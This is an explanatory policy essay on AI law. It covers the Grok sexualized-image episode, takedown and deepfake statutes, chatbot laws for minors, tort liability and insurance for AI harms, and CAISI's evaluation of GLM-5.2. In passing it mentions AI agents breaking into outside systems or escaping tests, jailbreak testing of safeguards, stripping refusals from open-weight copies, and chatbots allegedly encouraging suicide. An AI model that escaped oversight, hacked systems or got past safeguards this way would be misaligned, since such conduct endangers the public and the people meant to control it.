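The Federal Trade Commission began more gently, with a complaint website and letters reminding 15 large platforms of their duties, according to *FTC Begins Enforcing TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The agency then warned 12 "nudify" sites, which turn photographs of clothed people into nudes. JURIST reports that the sites allegedly violated the law by having no process for requesting removal. Such a site could apparently satisfy the takedown rule and keep making nude images if it added a form and answered requests within 48 hours.

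### The Grok images

The best test of these laws came early in 2026, months before the takedown duty took effect. Users of the social network X could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot of xAI, which also owned X, to change the person's clothes. Grok's account would then post the result publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of these were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated three million sexualized images, using a broader definition that included people in underwear or swimwear. It estimated that about 23,000 of these were of children,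 a projection from 101 images in a sample of 20,000, and its category is wider than the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Even so, the scale was new, since the largest forum for sexual deepfakes had hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act did not fit these events well. *Women and children are being digitally undressed on social media* (Padilla, 2026) reports that Grok would dress people in string or dental floss but would not show them naked, while the act's definition depends largely on uncovered genitals or nipples. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, thought that many of the skimpiest images might still be illegal and urged victims to request removal anyway, since platforms would want to avoid FTC penalties. But X did not yet have to answer such requests, and the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that they had apparently gone unanswered.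 It was also unclear who had knowingly published an image when a user typed the request and an automated account posted the picture.

X restricted Grok's image tools before any court or regulator forced it to. On January 8 it limited image generation on X to paying users, and on January 14 it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026)). By then several governments had opened investigations, and the prospect of legal trouble may have helped prompt the changes. Pfefferkorn pointed out that X could have switched the feature off at any time.

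California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation that same week. On January 16 he sent xAI a cease and desist letter that gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) noted that Bonta relied partly on a deepfake pornography law that was two weeks old. He accused xAI of "facilitating or aiding and abetting" the images as well as creating them, so California could pursue the supplier of the tool without first identifying millions of users. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that the investigation was still under way in mid-February.

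X's fix was incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that people could still make sexual images in private on Grok's app and website. On January 15, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the center's sample were still public, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that the problem continued.

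The European Union's broader Digital Services Act should have prompted X to look for this danger in advance, because it requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The European Commission opened an investigation, which Vergnolle treated as unfinished in December. A duty to assess risks in advance is therefore also weak if the company decides what to assess and the regulator takes most of a year to object.

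The EU has also adopted a narrow rule of this kind. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems meant for making nonconsensual intimate images or child abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) says the ban also covers systems put on the market "without reasonable safety measures" against such images. For this one harm, developers in Europe now have a pre-release duty similar to the reasonable care in SB 1047. Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones.

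### Election deepfakes and the First Amendment

California began early with election deepfakes. In a California State Assembly (2025) article, Assemblymember Marc Berman calls AB 730, Berman's own law of 2019, the first of its kind in the country. The 2024 package added three more:

- AB 2355 requires political committees to disclose that an advertisement contains AI-generated or substantially altered material. The state's campaign regulator enforces it and can impose fines of up to $5,000 per violation.
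- AB 2839 prohibited anyone from distributing deceptive AI-generated election material, knowingly and with malice, in the 120 days before a vote. Candidates, election officials and people who received the material could sue for damages and a court order.
- AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million Californian users to remove or label such material after a report. Candidates, officials and prosecutors could ask a court to order compliance, but not for a fine.

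Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued as soon as Newsom signed the bills. AB 2839 allowed parody only with a label in large letters, which Kohls said would fill the screen. On October 2, 2024, about two weeks after the law took effect and a month before the presidential election, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of it. He struck it down permanently in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. AB 2655 was struck down the same month on different grounds, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

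Most laws of this kind would face the same First Amendment problem. AB 2839 singled out political speech by its content, which a state may do only for a compelling reason and by the least restrictive means. Mendez thought that candidates could answer a false video with their own speech and that defamation law already covered the worst cases. The suits did not challenge AB 2355. Courts generally accept rules requiring disclosure of who made an advertisement, or how, more readily than bans on what it shows, so labeling laws like AB 2355, the sort Context Fund wanted, may last longer. But AB 2355 applies to registered committees, and an anonymous person who wants to deceive voters will not add a label.

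Laws on sexual images are more likely to survive in court. The highest courts of Illinois, Minnesota and Vermont have upheld laws against sharing real intimate pictures without consent, mainly because the victim's privacy is at stake and the pictures contribute nothing to public debate. Bans on the tools used to make fake ones are more vulnerable. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's new prohibition of nudification technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for the company but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". Feldman (2026), in *Grok Fakes Are Digital Assault. Make Them a Crime*, wants Congress to go further and prohibit any misuse of a person's likeness, which Feldman believes the First Amendment allows. Such a law would settle the question of the bikini images, but it would need careful exceptions for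 satire, or it could be struck down as AB 2839 was.

### Chatbots and minors

SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to chatbots that give humanlike answers and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations, which probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is software if a reasonable person could think it was human, and they must publish and follow a protocol for responding to talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

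These extra duties depend on what the operator knows, so a company that never asks a user's age has less to do. Another California law, AB 1043, should narrow that gap from January 2027 by making operating systems pass a user's age bracket to apps. The reminders are easy to check, because anyone with an account can wait three hours to see whether one appears. It is much harder to check whether a suicide protocol works, because that requires testing a model over long conversations with users in distress. In this respect, the narrow law depends on evaluation capacity as much as SB 1047 did. The first annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention are not due until July 2027.

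New York has had a similar law since November 2025, with reminders for users of all ages. Its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, whereas SB 243 leaves enforcement largely to private lawsuits. A stricter Californian bill, AB 1064, would have allowed children to use companion chatbots only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom vetoed it because it might have amounted to a ban. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It proposed age checks, a ban on AI companions for minors, and fines of up to $100,000 for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from children or encourage suicide. In the same month, Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. The announcement came after families had sued the company and before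 SB 243 took effect.

### Harms that nobody has listed

Narrow laws work best against acts like posting a fake nude, where the victim can identify herself, the image is evidence, and hardly any legislator will defend the culprit. Legislators could also pass narrow laws to address some catastrophic risks, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

Legislators have to identify a specific harm before they can pass a law against it. Sexual deepfakes of celebrities spread online in 2017, and publishing them became a federal crime in 2025. Congress had in mind a person who makes an image and then posts it, but within a year a chatbot was doing both on request. The laws in the 2024 package were not written with a developer's own agents in mind, so they would have done little about agents that broke into outside systems during a test. SB 1047 also listed harms, but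 it covered others of comparable severity, and it would have required developers to assess a model before release even if legislators had not foreseen exactly how it could cause a disaster.

Defenders of narrow laws reply that legislatures can add to the list as evidence arrives, and that waiting prevents many bad laws. Europe's ban shows that legislatures can act fairly quickly, since it took effect eleven months after the flood of Grok images. The argument is sound for harms that begin small or that a society can survive while it learns. It is much weaker for a biological attack, where the first clear evidence might be the attack itself. Legislators could still learn from near misses, such as a model that helps a tester with a dangerous step or an agent that escapes a test, but only if the developer notices them and tells someone.

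## Would liability after the fact prevent catastrophes?

A law that lists specific harms doesn't cover harms missing from the list. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, has no such list, so a court can hear a claim about a new kind of accident as soon as it has hurt somebody. The prospect of such claims might also make developers careful in advance. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that a company that expects to pay for damage has a financial reason to look for risks and build protections before it releases a model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks say that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026).

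Liability deters only if injured people can win their cases and the company can pay what it owes. Both conditions are doubtful for the largest harms.

### What an injured person has to prove

Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage that courts compensate. Judges often explain breach with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant was careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

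Whether AI developers have a legal duty to prevent crimes by their users is already in dispute. People must generally avoid injuring others by their own acts, but they have a much weaker duty to stop a third person from committing a crime. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI relied on this distinction in a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

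Causation may be even harder to prove. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen. The victims' families must show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, and the developer will reply that a textbook or a rival's model would have given the same help. This is the question of marginal risk again, except that a jury has to answer it about one attacker. A court may also decide that the terrorist's crime breaks the link between the developer and the deaths, unless the crime was foreseeable. Some scholars also argue that AI agents are too unpredictable for ordinary rules of causation. Herbosch (2025) disputes this in *Liability for AI Agents* and has a good case, because courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about.

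When a developer's own agent breaks into another company's systems, that company may struggle to recover damages. Negligence law mainly compensates injury to people and property, and many courts refuse claims for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in. The law professor Gabriel Weil, the leading advocate of using tort law against catastrophic AI risk, accepts that the law needs to change before it can serve this purpose (Weil 2026, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*).

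A plaintiff can also sue under product liability by arguing that the product had a defective design. Many courts require her to describe a feasible, safer design whose benefits would have outweighed its costs. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, traces this test to guidance for judges that the American Law Institute published in 1998, and observes that the test made design cases more like negligence than strict liability (liability without fault). In California, which is more favorable to plaintiffs, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury.

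A safer design is easier to specify for a chatbot that discusses self-harm than for a model that gives users too much information about virology. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, allege that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). In a virology case, expert witnesses would have to show that different training or a better filter would have stopped the attacker and left the model useful to biologists. Showing this would take the same evaluation capacity that Zoe Lofgren thought the field lacked in 2024.

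Courts will have to deal with these cases whether or not legislators act. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that tort law governs the release of the most capable models by default while regulation before release is weak. He defends negligence, with qualifications, as the most flexible tool available.

### Two proposals with different defendants

Anthropic proposed a version of this approach in a July 2024 letter to the California Assembly, offering to support SB 1047 if the bill were amended. The company wanted the bill to deter harm by holding developers responsible for outcomes, rather than by enforcing rules before any harm occurred. Developers would still write and publish safety plans, but would have wide discretion over what the plans said. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken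 reasonable care. Anthropic argued that safety methods were still experimental, so detailed rules might soon require the wrong things.

The legislature adopted much of Anthropic's proposal, and the final SB 1047 was already partway to a liability law. The proposal makes a case easier to prove, because plaintiffs can compare the company's conduct with its published plan. It also means they can still sue the developer when someone else misuses the model.

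a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* usually would not. Courts would start from a rebuttable presumption that the person who prompted a model is liable for an unlawful output. A plaintiff could overcome it where responsibility clearly lay with the developer, for instance because the developer had intentionally designed the product to do wrong. The presumption would let developers of open-weight models release them without answering for every later use, and would let startups get weak cases dismissed before the expensive stage in which each side demands documents.

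The guide also proposes several limits on what a losing developer would pay. Legislators would consider capping damages and setting a *statute of repose*, which bars claims made more than a fixed time after a product's release. Liability would be several and not joint, so each defendant would pay only for its own share of the fault. Under joint liability, a victim can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, which matters when the others cannot pay. By contrast, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would allow joint and several liability across developers, distributors and deployers. It would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to another business and rule out the defense that a model "acted on its own".

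a16z admits that developers are better placed than users to make a model safer. Its objection is that a company facing liability for misuse would overdo it, refusing whole categories of requests to avoid a few bad ones, and that only large companies could afford the litigation. That is a reasonable worry about everyday harms. But the presumption works best for a crime like fraud, where the user is the culprit. When a chatbot harms a teenager, the user is the victim (a16z allows that cases involving children may need special rules), and when an agent escapes from a test there is no user at all.

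The guide's precedents also support its proposal less than they appear to. The guide would model the caps and the time limit on the federal vaccine injury program and on a 1994 law protecting makers of small aircraft. The vaccine program pays injured people from a tax on each dose without requiring them to prove fault. Vaccines and aircraft also need government approval before sale, but a16z proposes similar protection from lawsuits without requiring such approval.

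### What a developer gains by being careful

Suppose that a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and that a precaution costing $200 million would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. The precaution would prevent $500 million of harm on average (0.5 percent of $100 billion), which is more than its cost, so the developer ought to take it and would be careless under Learned Hand's formula if it didn't.

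Now suppose the developer could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt. It would have no financial reason to care about the other $80 billion. The precaution would save it 0.5 percent of $20 billion, or $100 million, which is too little to persuade the developer to take it. If plaintiffs could prove causation only half the time, the saving would fall to $50 million.

| Invented case | Average payment if the harm occurs | Saved by the precaution | Worth $200 million to the developer? |
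|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can pay in full and plaintiffs always win | $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| Developer can pay only $20 billion | $20 billion | $100 million | No |
| The same, and plaintiffs win half the time | $10 billion | $50 million | No |
| The same, with damages capped at $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 million | No |

Lawyers call a defendant with too little money to pay its victims *judgment-proof*. Any plausible developer would be judgment-proof after a large enough catastrophe. At $10 million per life, close to the figure American agencies use when they weigh safety rules, damages for a million deaths would be $10 trillion.

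The $1 billion cap in the last row is also hypothetical, because a16z names no figure. Any cap below what the developer could pay weakens its incentive further. Several liability has a similar effect. If a jury assigned 5 percent of the fault to the developer and the rest to terrorists with no money, the developer would owe $5 billion instead of everything it has, and the precaution would save it $25 million even if plaintiffs always won. A statute of repose could eliminate the saving for harms that take years to appear.

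In a16z's favor, the sums omit that a developer collects only part of the benefit its model brings to the world. Making it pay for all of the harm could therefore discourage models that do more good than harm. This is a serious argument for limiting liability for small, frequent injuries, but a poor one for capping liability for catastrophes, where bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays.

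### Insurance, punitive damages and other repairs

If the problem is that the developer could not pay the damages, the government could require it to buy insurance. An insurer covering the full $100 billion in the example would charge at least $1 billion if the developer skipped the precaution and $500 million if it took it. Taking the precaution would therefore save the developer $500 million in premiums, or $250 million if plaintiffs won only half the time.

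Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer can tell which developers are careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm and when it increases it by shielding companies from the consequences of their mistakes, which economists call *moral hazard*. To limit this, an insurer can make the company pay part of each loss, inspect its practices, vary the premium or refuse cover. Insurers in some industries have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but in others they have underpriced cover to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information.

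Trout thinks insurance is more promising for catastrophes that harm outsiders than for faulty products, because customers already punish companies whose products fail. Trout favors a narrow law that would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, they would do so through a single specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Members of a mutual pay for one another's disasters, which gives them a reason to watch one another. The law would forbid a developer to rely on a pure captive, an insurer that it owns. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the subject, but argues against a broad and shallow mandate.

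Insurers have no claims history from which to price a disaster that has never happened, and they seem reluctant to guess. The title of a Washington think tank's paper, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026), describes the market's current direction. Insurance also depends on the threat of lawsuits. The California working group that Newsom set up after his veto suggested in a draft that insurance alone might make companies bear their costs. Weil and Arnold (2025) replied in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably would not work without liability. They were right, because a company that will never owe damages has no need to insure against them.

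Weil's remedy is to make developers pay for disasters that nearly happened. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil explained that ordinary damages cannot deter a harm too large for anyone to pay or insure, so courts should add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. In the example, the developer ignores $80 billion of harm that has a 1 percent chance of happening, or $800 million on average. Suppose the same carelessness also creates a 20 percent chance of a $10 million accident, which the precaution would cut to 10 percent. If a court awarded $4 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the precaution would save the developer another $400 million on average. With the original $100 million, the developer would save $500 million, which equals the precaution's value to society.

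Existing law is an obstacle to such an award. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, whereas this one would be 400 times. A developer might also find it cheaper to prevent the small accidents, or to hide them, than to reduce the danger they reveal. Weil has therefore stressed that the award should depend on how closely the small harm is linked to the large one. The scheme would not work well if warning shots were rare, as Weil concedes, and an engineered pandemic might well come without one.

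Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes strict liability, which already applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. They must pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. If the same rule covered frontier models, plaintiffs would not have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done, and developers would have a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of yet.

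However, strict liability does not solve the problem of limited assets, and in one respect makes it worse. The sums above are for strict liability, under which even a careful developer pays if disaster strikes. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, so the precaution saves its whole expected payment of $200 million (1 percent of $20 billion), which just covers the precaution's cost. Strict liability may still be the better rule if negligence is so hard to prove that plaintiffs usually lose.

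A safe harbor gives legal protection to those who meet stated conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes offers of immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure, which should in principle make companies more open. But the offer is worth only as much as the liability a developer expects to avoid. A developer that expects to pay $200 million will accept conditions costing up to that amount, but if it expects to lose only half the cases, it will accept conditions costing up to $100 million. a16z's caps would reduce the value of the offer further. Writing the conditions also requires expert judgment about good safety practice, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

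### Ball's case against relying on the courts

Ball thinks it would be a mistake to make tort law the main way of governing frontier AI. In the framework for private governance, Ball does not rule out lawsuits but considers them badly suited to the period when society first adjusts to advanced AI. Capabilities change within months, while courts take many years to develop standards and depend on which disputes reach them. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* similarly warns that judges without technical expertise could shape the technology in unintended ways before society has settled what it expects of AI.

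Ball's essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, also argues that new technologies in America have often flourished where the law limited their makers' exposure to lawsuits, citing COVID vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches and cell phone towers. These cases better support replacing liability with other oversight than simply limiting it, because federal regulators authorized the vaccines, license the launches and set limits on radio emissions. Ball's own plan follows the same pattern, since developers would need certification from private bodies before they were protected from lawsuits over users' misuse.

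The strongest objection to relying on liability is that courts are slow. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil expects harms from AI to be traceable, if imperfectly, to particular systems and companies, and treats that as a reason to prefer liability. Traceability helps courts identify who should pay, but it does not speed up their decisions.

### The suits against chatbot makers

The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a Florida mother brought after her 14-year-old son had long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot and then died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let her product liability claim proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court accepted that the app could be a product because her claims concerned defects in its design, not the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026,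 so no appeals court reviewed the reasoning.

The Raine family sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI answered that their son had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against the company. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among the twelve. Coordination lets the parties argue shared preliminary points before one judge, but it does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

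OpenAI has had less success keeping related cases out of federal court. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, sued there over ChatGPT's alleged part in the deaths, and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the suit because a similar one was already in state court. The judge refused in April 2026 (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)), and Courthouse News reports that he accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law.

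Plaintiffs continue to file suits. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three on October 16, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another suit, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

The cases about violence against other people matter most for catastrophic risk. A teenager who confides in a chatbot is the developer's customer, and courts are used to claims by customers. The victims of a biological attack would be strangers to the developer, like the people shot at Florida State. If courts hold that developers have no legal duty to people their users attack, liability will do little to deter the worst kinds of misuse.

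### Bills to widen or narrow liability

Congress could answer that question itself, and members have proposed opposite answers. Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act with Republican Josh Hawley on September 29, 2025. The bill would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and strict liability as grounds for suing. A business that deploys a system could be liable for misusing it or modifying it without authorization, but could otherwise ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent. The *AI LEAD Act* would also restrict contract terms that limit liability.

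The bill would also ease the burden of proof. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that a plaintiff could win without a safer alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", and that a jury could sometimes infer a defect from the circumstances of the accident.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the RISE Act in June 2025 to narrow liability. It would protect developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers disclose how the systems work and where they fail. NBC News reports that the protection would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct or self-driving vehicles. Trading protection for disclosure makes some sense when a doctor can check a diagnosis before acting on it. But the bill has little to do with catastrophes, because it covers systems used by licensed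 professionals, not those used by terrorists or agents that have escaped human oversight.

By the autumn of 2026, attention had moved to AI agents. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack other systems (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties, whose rights are now the least certain, to sue developers. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch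 Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Trahan's was still a discussion draft, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing new bills that combine liability with mandatory independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Combining the two is sensible because liability alone can be too weak an incentive. In the invented example, even if the law let plaintiffs win every time, the developer's saving would rise only from $50 million to $100 million, and it would still not spend the $200 million.

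## What would publicly funded testing add?

Negligence suits, insurance premiums and safety rules for chatbots all depend on knowing what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Several critics of SB 1047 thought the government should pay to find this out before it imposed duties on developers. Supporters of the bill wanted public testing too, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether the science has to mature before the law imposes duties or can develop alongside them.

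### Measure first, regulate later

Zoe Lofgren made the best-known case for waiting in an August 2024 letter, where she complained that no standardized tests existed. A poor test can pass a dangerous model, or exaggerate a danger and keep a useful model off the market. On this view, federal scientists should work out the methods first. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, already does similar work on fire safety and instrument calibration.

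Scott Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that NIST had just issued detailed draft guidance on the misuse of general-purpose models, and that leading developers had promised in Seoul to test their models. He argued that the bill's standards would improve as outside guidance improved, because the bill referred to that guidance. The NIST example only partly answers Lofgren, since a draft is not yet a standard and NIST was still issuing a second draft in January 2025, after the veto.

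The federal testing office in a16z's roadmap would focus on AI models' abilities that matter to national security, such as helping with a chemical or biological attack. Independent experts would help design the tests, and the results would show legislators how large the marginal risk was. A separate National AI Competitiveness Institute would lend computing power, data and evaluation tools to startups, researchers and agencies. a16z did not say what should happen if the office found a model dangerous.

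The investor group Context Fund wanted research grants instead of liability. In its *Alternative to SB 1047*, a message to Wiener from April 2024, Chris Lengerich also objected that the draft would put research, standard-setting and prosecution in one body without separating them. The legislature later dropped the new regulatory division in that draft and left enforcement to the Attorney General. Separating these roles is still a good principle, because a company will show more to a tester that cannot punish it. In American aviation, one agency investigates crashes and another regulates airlines. But the crash investigators can subpoena evidence, so a tester can be separate from the regulator without relying on a company's goodwill.

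### What one evaluation involves

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates the work involved in answering a single question about a model. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16, 2026, and CAISI published its findings a month later.

A tester first needs access to the model. Anyone could download GLM-5.2, so CAISI ran it on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers, and it repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that neither the compression nor its own setup had distorted the results. The American models in the comparison have private weights, so CAISI could only query them over the internet. It also needed versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer filters that normally block dangerous requests, and only the developers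 could provide those.

Next, the tester has to draw out the model's full ability, because an attacker will try to do so too. The model needs suitable instructions, tools, and software that lets it work through many steps. Small choices in this setup can change the result. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also noted that it tends to report lower scores than other evaluators on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, probably because of differences in prompts, tools and computing budgets. A low score may therefore mean only that the tester stopped too soon. CAISI allowed each model 300 messages per task in its main hacking test, but an attacker could allow 3,000.

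That test, ExploitBench, comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixed it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of possible milestones it reaches, from crashing the engine to running any code the attacker chooses. The table gives some of CAISI's results in percent, with standard errors.

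| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser engine) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software, public test) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, private test) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |

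GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test but 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. The gap may be wider because PortBench is harder, or because models can pick up the answers to public tests, but not private ones, from their training data. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. This is a clear benefit of publicly funded testing, because few customers could have checked the company's claim themselves. In July NIST announced a wider program that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

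CAISI combined many tests into one comparison using a statistical method borrowed from school examinations. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's assumed probability of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, and reported ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50 percent chance at a task, a model 400 points ahead should succeed ten times out of eleven. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6 on a set of narrow hacking tasks.

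These figures compare one model with another. To measure marginal risk, a tester has to compare what people can do with a model and without it, a difference researchers call uplift. This usually means recruiting people, giving only some of them the model, and setting them all the same task, which for biological weapons has to be a harmless substitute. The government is still working out how to do this well. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on November 24, 2026, is open for comment until late February 2027. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Lofgren was therefore right that SB 1047 relied on a quantity that had no standard measure.

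CAISI tested safeguards separately from ability. It gave GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, with and without jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model past its safeguards), and the model refused most of them. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, although CAISI checked only whether the answers were compliant and detailed, not whether they were correct. These results understate how easily someone could misuse the model, because anyone running their own copy can remove its tendency to refuse. CAISI acknowledged this but did not test such a copy.

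Finally, the tester has to report how uncertain the results are. Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The institutes could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. One test used a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That proves it can break into a network with no active defenders, but with one success in ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 44 percent.

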